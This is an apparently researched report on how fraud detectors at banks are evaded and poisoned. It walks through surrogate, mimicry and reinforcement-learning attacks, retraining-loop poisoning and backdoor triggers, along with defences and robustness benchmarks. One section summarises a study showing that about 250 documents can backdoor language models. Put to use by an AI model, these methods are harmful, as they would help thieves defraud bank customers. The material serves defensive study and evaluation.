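Carminati and colleagues used two sets of real transfers from one banking group, 548,833 from 2012–13 and 470,801 from 2014–15. Both contained only honest transfers, so the researchers worked with bank staff to add artificial frauds. They trained six detectors on the later set and a surrogate on the earlier one, then simulated attacks on customers' accounts in February 2015. Each detector flagged the 1% of transfers it scored highest. For each victim, the attacker planned 20 transfers of €2,500, 10 of €10,000 or 5 of €15,000. The table gives the range across these three plans.

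| Detector | Ordinary test frauds missed | Evasive frauds missed, no inside knowledge | Evasive frauds missed, features known | Victims for whom the bank noticed the attack, no inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 52–65% | 68–93% |
| Boosted trees | 6% | 80–87% | 73–93% | 26–69% |
| Active learning (uses analysts' feedback) | 10% | 54–84% | 64–90% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 85–93% | 22–44% |
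| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer (in use at the bank) | 89% | 75–95% | Not tested | 6–26% |

The paper claims that evasion succeeded 60% to 100% of the time, though a few of its results are as low as 45%. Banksealer, which the researchers could not tune, already missed 89% of the simpler artificial frauds, so its high evasion rates are weak evidence that the attack works. The random forest's results are much better evidence, because it missed only 4% of the simpler frauds but about 60% of the evasive ones.

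An attacker who knew how the bank computed its features, or who had the bank's training data, did about as well as one who knew nothing. Only an attacker with complete knowledge did much better. This attacker could run an exact copy of the detector and make only transfers that were certain to pass, so the evasion rate was 100%.

With transfers of €15,000, the fully informed attacker got €7.7 million past the random forest and the uninformed one got €8.1 million. The informed attacker took less because it gave up many profitable transfers to be certain of evading the detector. But the uninformed attacker's total is too high, because it includes every transfer the detector passed, even if the detector had flagged another from the same account. A real bank would probably have frozen the account after that flag.

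A thief has to get a whole series of transfers past the detector, which was much harder than getting one through. Against the random forest, the uninformed attacker completed a series unnoticed for 7% of victims with transfers of €2,500 and for 32% with transfers of €15,000. Carminati and colleagues conclude that the method would be very risky for a real criminal. They tested surrogates only on data from the same bank, so a surrogate trained on another bank's customers might do worse.

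A surrogate is less useful to an attacker when it is less accurate. *AdvBench*, a master's thesis by Biarese from the same university, found gradient attacks far less effective than attacks that use only a model's decisions, except when the attacker knew everything about the detector. The thesis suggests this was because the surrogates used for the gradient attacks were less precise.

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* reports the test closest to real conditions, which shows that an attack developed on a surrogate model can get past a working fraud detector. The researchers used the surrogate to develop 44 altered frauds, then submitted them to a detector in daily use. The detector gave 35 of them a lower score than the original fraud and accepted 6 of the 44 (13.6%) without any human check. With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%.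 The researchers kept the company and the type of transaction secret, and they assumed that the attacker had the training data.

### Imitating honest customers

In a mimicry attack, the fraudster makes payments that look like those of honest customers, without trying to model the detector. The fraudster needs examples of honest payments but no labelled frauds. Almost any sample of a bank's payments will do, because so few of them are fraudulent.

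If a typical honest payment is €40, made during the day, the thief abroad can copy it and score 2% on the invented detector, but it earns only €40. A second and third payment in the same hour would still pass, but a fourth would score 19% and the bank would flag it. Mimicry is therefore safe but earns money slowly, unless the thief can choose victims who usually spend a lot.

Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, tested mimicry on Banksealer using real transfers from a large Italian bank. Their attacker knew how the system worked and disguised frauds as the customer's normal transfers. The attack hid a considerable number of frauds, but Banksealer still detected up to 80% of all the frauds with a false-alarm rate below 10%. It did far worse in the 2020 test, probably partly because the detectors in that test could flag only 1%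 of transfers. At a 10% false-alarm rate, a bank with a million honest transfers would have 100,000 false alarms, far more than it could investigate.

In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi and colleagues tried a simpler form of mimicry against card-fraud detectors. The attacker fits a statistical distribution to 1,000 honest payments and draws new payments from it at random. Using more examples barely helped. When the attacker could set every feature, up to 86% of the payments got past a random forest and 90% past a neural network. When the attacker had no access to the card's and the shop's past payments, as is the case for most thieves, the best results fell to 26% and 33%. Imitating the average customer often fails because the detector compares each payment with the usual payments for that card and shop.

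### Learning from accepted and blocked cards

A thief with no data can still learn from the bank's responses, though standard attacks that do this waste queries. The Boundary attack, for example, starts from any input the model accepts and moves it step by step towards the original, querying the model at each step. This keeps the result close to the original, but a card thief rarely needs it to be close.

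Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2024) tested existing attacks under the conditions of card fraud, and naive random sampling outperformed all of them. This is plausible, since a thief who picks a random amount up to €900, shops by day and makes no more than one payment an hour would beat the invented detector about half the time without learning anything about it. Lunghi et al. conclude that a bank cannot judge its detector's security by running standard attacks against it.

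*FRAUD-RLA* improves on random sampling through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each accepted payment:

1. The program reads what the thief knows about the card, such as its brand.
2. A small neural network suggests an average value for each feature the thief controls, and how widely to vary the values around it. It can also learn which features should change together.
3. The program draws a payment from this range and submits it.
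4. It receives a reward of 1 if the bank accepts the payment and 0 if not.
5. It adjusts the network so that successful choices become more likely, then moves on to the next payment.

The program first varies its payments widely to explore, then mostly repeats what works. The table gives its average success rate over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts, alongside the best mimicry attack. In the simulated payments, the attacker could not see any of the aggregated features. In the real payments, the attacker controlled a quarter of the features, knew another quarter but could not change them, and could not see the remaining half.

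| Data and detector | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments, neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Simulated payments, random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Real payments, neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |
| Real payments, random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |

On the simulated payments, the two detectors caught 81% and 82% of ordinary frauds, so a bank that compared them on those frauds alone would have had no reason to prefer the forest. The forest is probably harder to fool because its score changes in steps. Once the amount is below the lowest amount at which any tree splits, reducing it further doesn't change the score, whereas in a neural network one extreme feature may outweigh all the others.

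The real payments show that a forest is not always safe. The simulated payments, though artificial, are the better guide here, because the real ones have the same kind of blended features as the data in *Foe for Fraud*, and the researchers chose at random which features the attacker could control.

The researchers also balanced their data so that half the payments were fraudulent. They argue that this does not directly affect the attack, but it does affect the detectors. The precision and recall they report for the simulated payments imply that the detectors wrongly flagged about 4% of honest payments. Few banks could disturb that many customers, so a real detector would have to be more lenient, which would make it easier to evade. On the other hand, a bank would retrain its detector, which the researchers did not do.

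The thief also needs enough stolen cards. If each failure uses up one card, 4,000 attempts against the neural network would use up about 120 cards and produce 3,880 successful frauds. The same number of attempts against the random forest would use up about 2,880 cards and produce 1,120 successes, or 2.6 cards per success. Whether that is profitable depends on the price of stolen cards and how much each fraud brings in. *FRAUD-RLA* also assumes that the thief learns the result of each attempt immediately and can try without limit. Lunghi and colleagues say that for such reasons it poses no immediate threat to any system in use.

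### Fraud rings and graph-based detectors

Some detectors use connections as well as individual records. They treat accounts, reviewers or patients as points in a graph, join the points that have something in common, and use a graph neural network to score each point partly by its neighbours. Such a detector can catch a ring of fraudsters who each look innocent alone, but the ring can also evade it by adding innocent-looking neighbours.

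Suppose a simple detector averages an account's own suspicion score with those of its neighbours. Three fraudulent accounts, each with a score of 0.9, are connected to one another, so each averages 0.9. The ring then opens six new accounts with ordinary behaviour and scores of 0.1, and connects each of them to all three. The average for every fraudulent account falls to (3 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.1) ÷ 9, or about 0.37. The same six accounts protect the whole ring, so the number of new accounts per member falls as the ring grows. Real graph networks learn how much weight to give each neighbour, and their scores are harder to dilute.

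*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) automates this kind of attack with a program called MonTi. Given a set of fraudulent points to hide, MonTi designs all the fake points and their connections at once and sets the number of connections for each fake point. Earlier programs mostly built them one after another and gave every fake point the same number of connections. MonTi beat the best of these programs on five real graphs.

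The graphs covered spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud, so the results may not carry over to payments. Anyone can create a reviewer's account in a minute, but a bank checks each new customer's identity. A fraud ring that already recruits people to receive stolen money could use their accounts, though each extra connection between those accounts leaves a record that investigators can follow.

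### Do real criminals use these methods?

None of these studies documents a criminal using gradients, a surrogate model or reinforcement learning against a payment detector. Researchers carried out the attacks, and in the 2020 bank test even the ordinary frauds were artificial. The trial on a working detector in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* shows only that such an attack is possible.

Research on real fraudsters points to cruder methods. Lunghi, Paldino and colleagues (2023) modelled how card fraudsters' behaviour develops over time. This earlier work on first payments with stolen cards suggests that most thieves do not begin by imitating their victim, though they may adapt as they see which payments go through.

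Criminals have some of the tools for a more sophisticated attack. According to Carminati, Polino and colleagues, financial malware infected about 2.8 million personal devices in 2016, and a data breach could supply the transactions to train a surrogate model. Lack of motivation may be the greater obstacle, because if one stolen card in five works anyway, a thief can buy more cards instead.

A bank would also find it difficult to recognise such an attack. Transfers made with the 2020 method would tend to cluster just after an hour, a day or a week had passed since one of the customer's own, and a bank could search its confirmed frauds for that pattern. Reinforcement learning would produce widely varied payments at first, then narrow to a few types that succeeded. Thieves who told one another what worked would produce the same pattern, so the fraud records alone may not show whether software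 was involved.

Speed might be a better clue. A program making ten attempts a minute would finish 4,000 in under seven hours, before a detector retrained overnight had changed. It would need thousands of cards ready to use, and a burst that size might itself alert the bank. A slower program could spread its attempts over weeks, but the bank would have retrained the detector many times by then.

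## How can a fraud detector be corrupted through its training data?

A bank that retrains its detector on recent payments lets fraudsters contribute to the training data, even if they have no access to the bank's databases. If a fraudulent payment goes undetected and nobody reports it, the bank labels it as genuine and trains the next model on it. As Biarese points out, a successful evasion attack on a regularly retrained detector is therefore also a poisoning attack.

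### The retraining loop

Suppose a fraud detector uses only the payment amount. It was trained on eight genuine payments averaging €100 and eight fraudulent ones averaging €900. It flags any payment closer to the fraudulent average than to the genuine one, so its limit is €500. Before each retraining, a fraudster makes two payments just under the limit, and the bank records both as genuine.

| Round | Limit | Each fraud | Average "genuine" payment after retraining | New limit |
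|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €500 | €490 | €178 | €539 |
| 2 | €539 | €530 | €237 | €568 |
| 3 | €568 | €560 | €283 | €591 |

After three rounds, the detector accepts a fraudulent payment of €590, which the first model would have flagged. The limit rises more slowly each time because each new pair of frauds is added to a larger set of payments. If the bank had started with 8,000 genuine payments instead of eight, the first two frauds would have raised the limit by only about five cents.

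An accepted fraud also changes the victim's payment history, which the bank uses to compute the aggregated features. If a customer has made ten transfers averaging €200 and a fraud of €750 gets through, the average rises to €250. Another €750 transfer is then three times the average instead of 3.75 times. This change can happen before any retraining, regardless of how many payments the bank has on file.

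### Tests on an Italian bank's transfers

Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated the whole attack in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023). Like the team behind the 2020 evasion tests, they work at the Politecnico di Milano. They used two sets of real transfers from one Italian bank, about 588,000 from 2012–13 and 476,000 from 2014–15. Around 1% of each set was fraud, nearly all of it artificial.

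This attacker, like the one in the 2020 tests, had access to the victims' accounts and rehearsed each fraud on a surrogate model. If the surrogate rejected a fraud, the attacker lowered the amount and tried again. After the bank retrained its detector, the attacker tried larger frauds. Each simulation covered 30 victims over two months, and the attack on a victim ended if the bank flagged a fraud.

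The attacker followed one of three strategies. The conservative one aimed to raise the amounts by 75% per round, with each increase capped at €2,500. The medium one aimed for 125%, capped at €4,000, and the greedy one for 175%, capped at €5,000. The more cautious strategies added more transfers instead. The table shows the money stolen, in thousands of euros, from detectors retrained every two weeks.

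| Detector | Conservative, no inside knowledge | Medium, no inside knowledge | Greedy, no inside knowledge | Greedy, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42 | 57 | 65 | 347 |
| Active learning | 47 | 49 | 63 | 280 |
| Boosted trees | 147 | 149 | 265 | 468 |
| Neural network | 218 | 309 | 273 | 488 |
| Logistic regression | 231 | 300 | 239 | 871 |
| Support vector machine | 187 | 335 | 350 | 1,029 |

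The bank lost the most money when its detector was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the linear boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Greedier attackers usually stole more, though not against every detector. Attackers who knew the features and the retraining schedule, but not the model, had no consistent advantage over those who knew nothing. As in the 2020 tests, the bank never caught attackers with full knowledge. It caught the others for 53% to 91% of victims, but often only after several frauds had gone through.

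These totals do not show how much of the loss came from poisoning. In the tests without full knowledge, accepted frauds made up only 0.01% to 0.02% of all transfers. Weekly takings grew by 21% to 128% on average, but the attacker was deliberately raising the amounts, and each accepted fraud also altered the victim's history. Paladini and colleagues compared weekly with two-weekly retraining and found no substantial difference overall. A test against a detector that never retrained would have separated the effect of poisoning from these other causes.

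Ventura's master's thesis from the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2021–22), found that more frequent retraining could greatly increase losses. Ventura attacked eight detectors with a method that could also imitate the victim's internet address and other connection details. With full knowledge and transfers within Italy, the attacker stole €5.6 million to €11.3 million from detectors that retrained weekly, but €1.0 million to €2.7 million from those that retrained every two weeks. Weekly retraining gave the attacker more rounds to raise the amounts. Without inside knowledge, the retraining schedule made little difference to the range of losses.

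Ventura's largest total, €11.3 million, is hard to believe as a forecast. It would require stealing an average of more than €750,000 from each of the attack's 15 victims within eight weeks. Few customers keep that much money in an account, and even fewer would fail to notice its loss.

### Training on generated frauds

Paladini and colleagues also designed a defence, in which the bank invents evasive frauds before criminals do:

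1. The bank trains its detector as usual.
2. It picks genuine transfers at random and keeps their amount and time, but changes details such as the recipient's account and the internet address.
3. It runs these altered transfers through the detector and keeps the ones that pass.
4. It puts them into the training data in place of the originals, labelled as fraud, and trains the detector again.

This is a form of adversarial training suited to bank transfers. The table shows the reduction in money stolen, averaged over the three strategies.

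| Detector | No inside knowledge | Features known | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 99% | 100% | 76% |
| Random forest | 93% | 83% | 70% |
| Support vector machine | 91% | 86% | 73% |
| Logistic regression | 75% | 72% | 56% |
| Neural network | 57% | 65% | 35% |
| Active learning | 6% | 56% | 24% |

The defence helped the active-learning system least. That system combines a random forest with a neural network that looks for unusual transfers. In one test on it, the attacker stole 32% more than before. Attackers with full knowledge still escaped detection almost every time, although they found fewer victims they could rob safely.

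The defence works mainly by stopping the first fraud against each victim. Once one fraud had succeeded, later ones were harder to stop, and in some tests the amount stolen each week then grew faster than it had without the defence. The defence may also be less effective against Ventura's attacker, who can imitate some of the details that it relies on being different.

The defence raised false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. Without it, the detectors wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of honest transfers. At a 5% rate, a bank with a million honest transfers would have 50,000 false alarms before the defence and about 57,000 to 91,000 after it. A real bank would probably need a more lenient detector, so in this respect the tests may understate theft.

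Researchers at the Politecnico di Milano later compared six defences against two poisoning attacks, again on an Italian bank's transfers. The best defence against the first attack cut losses by 28% on average. A different defence worked best against the second, cutting losses by 56% on average but by only 13% when the attacker had full knowledge. A bank therefore cannot choose a defence by its result against a single attack.

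### Backdoors, false labels and poisoned updates

The retraining loop gradually makes a detector more likely to accept a certain kind of payment. A backdoor instead trains it to make an exception for payments that contain a hidden trigger. The detector's other decisions stay largely unchanged, so ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes such an attack on a malware detector. The attacker chose certain malware and created training examples that made the detector accept it while still catching other malware. The examples had to resemble harmless programs so that they would be harder to spot.

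For a payment detector, the trigger might be a rarely used currency combined with an unusual phone model. A criminal could make many small, legitimate purchases with that combination, wait for the bank to retrain the detector, and then use the same combination for fraud. The features that the bank calculates would have to preserve the combination, because the detector receives only those features.

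An insider, such as a dishonest investigator, can poison the data more directly by marking a detected fraud as genuine. The fraudster in the retraining loop cannot choose the labels and has to get each fraud past the detector. In the example with eight payments of each kind, relabelling one €900 fraud would raise the limit from €500 to €544, a larger increase than the fraudster achieved with two evasive payments.

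In federated training, several banks train one detector together, and a dishonest or hacked member can send false weight changes without inventing any payments. Suppose nine banks each propose adding 0.1 to the weight for a new country, and a tenth proposes subtracting 3. The average is −0.21, so one bank has turned the increase proposed by the other nine into a decrease. Taking the median instead would give +0.1, and capping each change at 0.2 in either direction would give an average of +0.07.

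Both remedies have drawbacks. A bank with unusual customers may have good reason to propose a large change, and taking the median would discard it. The cryptography that hides each bank's update for privacy also prevents the server from seeing which bank sent an extreme one, so the banks would need a way to prove that their updates stay within the cap without revealing them.

### Does the number or the share of poisoned records matter?

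Lunghi and colleagues argued in 2023 that poisoning is a much smaller concern than evasion in fraud detection, because production systems process so many payments that even many fraudsters working in parallel would find it extremely hard to inject enough to affect training. This argument is strong if the effect of poisoning depends on the share of poisoned records. To match the share in the Milan tests, fraudsters attacking a company with 100 million payments would need roughly 12,000 to 24,000 undetected frauds.

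Research on language models suggests that the share of training data that is poisoned is sometimes the wrong measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work. The researchers added documents in which random text followed a made-up keyword, to train the models to produce gibberish whenever the keyword appeared.

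In the main tests, 250 such documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect it. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task.

Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen document into the training data, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could make that page longer.

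There are several reasons why the result may not carry over to a fraud detector:

- Clean text contained no examples of the made-up keyword, so adding more of it gave the model no evidence against the backdoor. A larger bank, by contrast, will usually have more correctly labelled frauds that resemble the poisoned ones.
- A language model has room to memorise rare patterns. The boosted-tree detector that Paladini and colleagues tested had 32 trees, each checking at most two conditions in a row, so it had far less.
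- Anyone can write anything on a web page, but a payment has fixed fields, and the bank computes the features and assigns the label.

The closest parallel is a backdoor triggered by a very rare combination of payment details. A large bank might have no more examples of that combination than a small one, so the same number of poisoned payments could be enough for both. The result from Souly and colleagues is a good reason to test fraud detectors for backdoors, but they tested only language models, so it does not show that 250 payments would corrupt a fraud detector.

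### What happens when customers complain?

Customers' complaints are probably the biggest obstacle to the retraining loop. Paladini and colleagues assumed that the bank protects a victim only if the detector flags a fraud, but real customers read their statements and are likely to dispute a missing €5,000.

Disputes can also leave the detector stricter than it was before the attack. In the example with the limit of €500, suppose the victims report all six frauds after the third round. The bank relabels them as fraud and retrains the detector. The average fraud falls from €900 to €740, the average genuine payment returns to €100, and the limit drops to €420, below the original €500.

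The correction takes time, however. If customers need a month to complain and the bank retrains every week on all recent payments, a fraud may influence about four models before its label is corrected. The attacker can make money in those weeks. Some frauds are never relabelled because the customer overlooks a small charge or misses the deadline for reporting it.

Nobody will dispute a payment that a criminal makes from their own account. A fraud ring could therefore use its own accounts to make a shop or a type of purchase look safe to the detector, though this would tie up the ring's money and leave records that investigators can follow. Customer complaints would do little to counter a backdoor built this way until the criminals began using it for fraud.

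### Protecting the training data

The simplest defence is for a bank to leave undisputed payments out of training until the period for complaints has passed, because most frauds will have the right label by then. But the detector then also learns about honest customers' new habits a month late. The two-model design by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues is a useful compromise, because the model that uses recent data learns only from payments that investigators have checked.

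Waiting is more effective if the bank also records where each label came from, such as an investigator's decision, a customer's complaint or the end of the complaint period. When the bank confirms a fraud, it can use these records to find earlier payments to the same recipient that it accepted without a check. If it discovers a dishonest investigator, it can remove all of that person's labels and retrain the model. The bank cannot identify the first false label this way, but it can limit how long the damage lasts.

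Some defences delete unusual training records, on the assumption that poisoned ones stand out. Paladini and colleagues tried two versions and found no consistent benefit. With an attacker who had no inside knowledge, average losses ranged from 19% lower to 46% higher, a spread they attribute to the random choice of victims. The frauds were designed to resemble the victims' normal transfers, so an outlier detector had little to find. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* also describes attacks designed to pass this kind of filter. Deleting outliers may still catch clumsy poisoning, but it also removes legitimate, unusual payments that the detector needs to learn from.

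A bank can keep a trusted set of payments that staff have checked by hand, and add new data only after someone has verified it. It can test each new model on this set, or train a second model on it and look for payments on which the two models disagree. The set goes out of date as customers' habits change, and checking is expensive. A random check is also unlikely to find much poisoned data. At the rates in the Milan tests, a sample of 10,000 transfers would contain only one or two accepted frauds.

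Before a new model goes live, the bank can run it and the old one on the same payments and see where their decisions differ. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because, according to the survey *When AI Meets Wall Street*, slow poisoning of credit and fraud models can shift their thresholds while headline accuracy appears stable. It is better to compare results for particular groups, such as large transfers to new recipients, and to include known frauds close to the limit.

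A bank should also compare each new model with models older than the last one. In the three-round example, the limit rose by €39, €29 and €23. A bank that investigated only increases of more than €50 would have approved every new model, although the total rise was €91. Comparing the final model with an older one trained on trusted data would have revealed the change. Inflation or a change in customers' habits could cause a similar rise, so investigators would still have to check the payments behind it before blaming an attacker.

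## How is a fraud detector's robustness measured, and which defences hold up?

A bank can estimate how well its fraud detector would withstand evasion by attacking it with the methods fraudsters might use and counting how many attacks succeed. The count depends heavily on which changes to the records the tester allows. An attack program may produce a record that could not exist, or change a field that no fraudster can reach, and these successes would cost the bank nothing because fraudsters could not reproduce them.

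Suppose someone applies for a loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year, with a monthly instalment of $332. A program that adjusts each field separately might lower the loan to $9,000 but leave the instalment at $332, when it should now be $299. The lender's software can reject that application before the model scores it. The program might instead improve the credit bureau's record of the applicant's past debts. Such a record could exist, but the applicant cannot create it.

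### The same attack under four sets of rules

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much these rules matter, using a tenth of each of four public datasets. They kept a fifth of each tenth for testing. The last column gives the number of frauds or defaults that this should leave in each test set.

| Dataset | Records | Share that are frauds or defaults | Frauds or defaults in the test set |
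|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card payments from 2013 | 284,807 | 0.17% | about 10 |
| IEEE-CIS (online payments) | 590,540 | 3.5% | about 410 |
| Lending Club (loans) | 1,340,968 | 20% | about 5,360 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | about 160 |

They trained a small neural network, boosted trees, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities of those two models and a logistic regression. Their main attack follows the neural network's gradient for ten steps and can move each feature by at most 0.1, which for a numerical feature means a tenth of a standard deviation. They ran this attack under four protocols:

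1. Unconstrained: the attack can change anything, and every success counts.
2. Filtered: the attack runs in the same way, and a checker then rejects the impossible records.
3. Constrained: the program repairs the record after every step, for example by recalculating the instalment from the loan amount, interest rate and term.
4. Masked: the program repairs the record and also leaves alone any feature that the attacker could not change.

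The table shows the average number of feasible flips over three runs. A feasible flip is an altered record that changes the model's decision and still obeys business rules.

| Protocol | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtered | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| Masked | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

Once the attack program kept the instalment consistent as it worked, it found thousands of valid applications that fooled the model, with the same limit on changes. A lender that relied on filtering would have wrongly concluded that its model was almost impossible to fool, because the filter mostly measured the program's failure to keep applications consistent.

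Masking had opposite effects on the Lending Club and IEEE-CIS data. *FraudBench* also reports the share of all flips that were feasible, which lets readers calculate the total number of flips.

| | Lending Club, all flips | Of which feasible | IEEE-CIS, all flips | Of which feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | about 2,830 | 2,071 | about 200 | 94 |
| Masked | 2,832 | 2,832 | 4 | 4 |

On the Lending Club data, the attack flipped about as many decisions with the mask as without it. Borrowers supply the loan amount, their income and the purpose of the loan, and these fields were enough to change the model's decision. The mask only stopped the attack from altering other fields and breaking rules that the repair step did not cover. On IEEE-CIS, the model relied mostly on fields that the payment company computes and the customer cannot change, so the mask removed nearly all the attacker's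 influence.

### How far to trust these numbers

The credit-card results are too noisy to use. PR-AUC measures how well the model ranks frauds above honest payments. The test set has only about 10 frauds, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes PR-AUC by around 0.1. The attack appeared to lower PR-AUC from 0.683 to 0.598, but the scores varied by more than that between runs without any attack.

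The flips also include changes that no fraudster would make, because the program attacks every record in the test set, making good borrowers look risky as well as bad ones look safe. On the Lending Club data, PR-AUC fell from 0.308 to 0.105. A random ranking would score 0.20, and one that rated every good loan as riskier than every default would score about 0.11. The attack had therefore almost completely reversed the ranking, which is much easier when it can move the two groups in opposite directions.

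On IEEE-CIS, the filtered PR-AUC is 0.433, exactly the score with no attack. Zeng and colleagues describe filtering as removing invalid records, but that would have left no altered records to score, so they probably put the originals back. This weakens their finding that filtering reversed the model ranking in a black-box attack on the same data, where the neural network had ranked first and the boosted trees last. If most of the filtered records were originals, the new ranking mainly shows which model is better without an attack. The team ran no constrained version of that black-box attack, so *FraudBench* does not show whether trees or neural networks better resist a realistic fraudster.

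Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of 0.1 does not represent a limit on money or effort. It also rules out some easy changes. The IEEE-CIS data has a column for each card brand, with a 1 for the right brand and a 0 for the others. If no value can move by more than 0.1, the right brand still has at least 0.9, and the repair step always restores it. The constrained attack could therefore never switch a payment to another brand, although a thief with several stolen cards can easily do so.

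### Budgets in money

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) replaces the limit on distance with a budget. Each change to a feature has a cost, and the attacker looks for an altered version x′ of the record x that fools the model while keeping the total cost c(x, x′) within the budget B. Changing a feature in one direction can cost more than changing it in the other.

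They also considered an attacker who cares about profit. If g(x) is what a successful fraud brings in, this attacker goes ahead only when

g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

where τ is the smallest profit worth having. Suppose the necessary changes cost €30. A fraud worth €200 still makes €170, but one worth €20 loses €10, and a thief would not bother. A test that counts both as one success each overstates the danger of the small fraud and understates that of the large one.

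Kireev and colleagues attacked fraud detectors on the IEEE-CIS payments, letting the attacker change only the card type, email domain and device type. Averaged over three kinds of model, the attack succeeded for 45% of payments with a budget of $10 and 57% with $30. Against TabNet, a neural network, it could succeed for nearly every payment, at an average profit of $125. On the same data, the masked attacker in *FraudBench* flipped four decisions. The models differ, but the attack rules probably explain much of the gap, because the *FraudBench* attacker could change many features slightly, while Kireev's could change three features completely.

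One weakness of measuring robustness by an attacker's budget is that someone has to guess the price of each change. Kireev and colleagues point out that a bank needs only a lower bound on that price, because a detector that resists an attacker who pays $5 for a new device also resists one who pays $20. They also assumed that the features the attacker changes are independent of each other, which is more realistic for an email address than for a count of recent payments. Their attacker could query the model freely and see its exact score, which few card thieves can do.

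### Other benchmarks

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) avoids some of the problems in *FraudBench*. It alters only records that a criminal would want to alter, such as bad loans and phishing addresses, and only those the model had classified correctly. An attack that produces an impossible record counts as a failure. The main attack combines a gradient method with a search that mixes and mutates candidate records, and both parts try to keep the records possible as they go.

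Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural networks on their version of the Lending Club data. The networks recognised between 66% and 70% of bad loans without an attack, but between 0% and 54% under attack. A lender comparing the five in the usual way, without attacking them, would not have seen this difference. The researchers also found that, for normally trained networks, resistance to an unconstrained attack did not predict resistance to a constrained one. However, they tested no decision trees, which many fraud detectors use, and only one of their five datasets comes from finance.

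AURORA, a newer tool, gives an attack less weight the further the altered record moves from the original, and adds a penalty for invalid categories. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tests it on a model for detecting network intrusions. AURORA produces a single score, which is convenient for comparing models. But an implausible record keeps some weight however far it has moved, whereas a bank's software would reject an impossible payment.

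Even recent tests often don't account for which features an attacker can change. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lets the attacker alter every feature and lists this among its limitations.

### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

A defence can do well in any of these tests because the attack was poorly suited to breaking it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends an adaptive attack, which the tester designs once the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. If the designers then change the defence, the tester has to start again.

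A bank that rounds its fraud detector's scores to the nearest 10% might record a perfect result against a gradient attack, even though the detector is barely harder to evade. After rounding, a tiny change to a payment almost never changes the score, so the gradient is zero and the attack can't use it to find changes that lower the score. But nearly every payment that got past the detector before would still do so, and a fraudster who guessed at amounts would find them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives this effect, called gradient masking, as a typical reason why standard attacks fail, and considers tests by attackers who ignore the defence "of very limited utility".

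In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive tests. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. If they are right, a bad score on an automated benchmark such as *FraudBench*, *TabularBench* or AURORA is strong evidence that a detector is weak, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

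*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) applies the same rule to defences for a commercial language model. A bank can apply it by giving its testers the detector's design, features and defences, and letting them write their own attacks. They should run several attacks and count a fraud as successful if any of them gets it through. Two attacks that each beat the detector on 30% of frauds may together beat it on 30% to 60%, depending on how many of those frauds are the same.

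### Adversarial training

The best-supported defence against evasion is adversarial training, which teaches the model with attacks on itself. In the version with a budget, the bank looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ max_{x′ ∈ F(x), c(x, x′) ≤ B} ℓ(f_θ(x′), y)

averaged over the training records. F(x) is the set of valid records into which the attacker could turn x, and ℓ is the loss. The inner part finds the affordable alteration that fools the current model most. The outer part adjusts the weights so that even this record gets the right label. Training alternates between the two. The model gradually stops relying on features that are cheap to change, such as the hour of a payment, and puts more weight on the rest.

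The table gives the PR-AUC that *FraudBench* reports for each defence under attack, with the undefended neural network's score on unaltered data for comparison. It covers only masked attacks.

| Dataset | No defence, no attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
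| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

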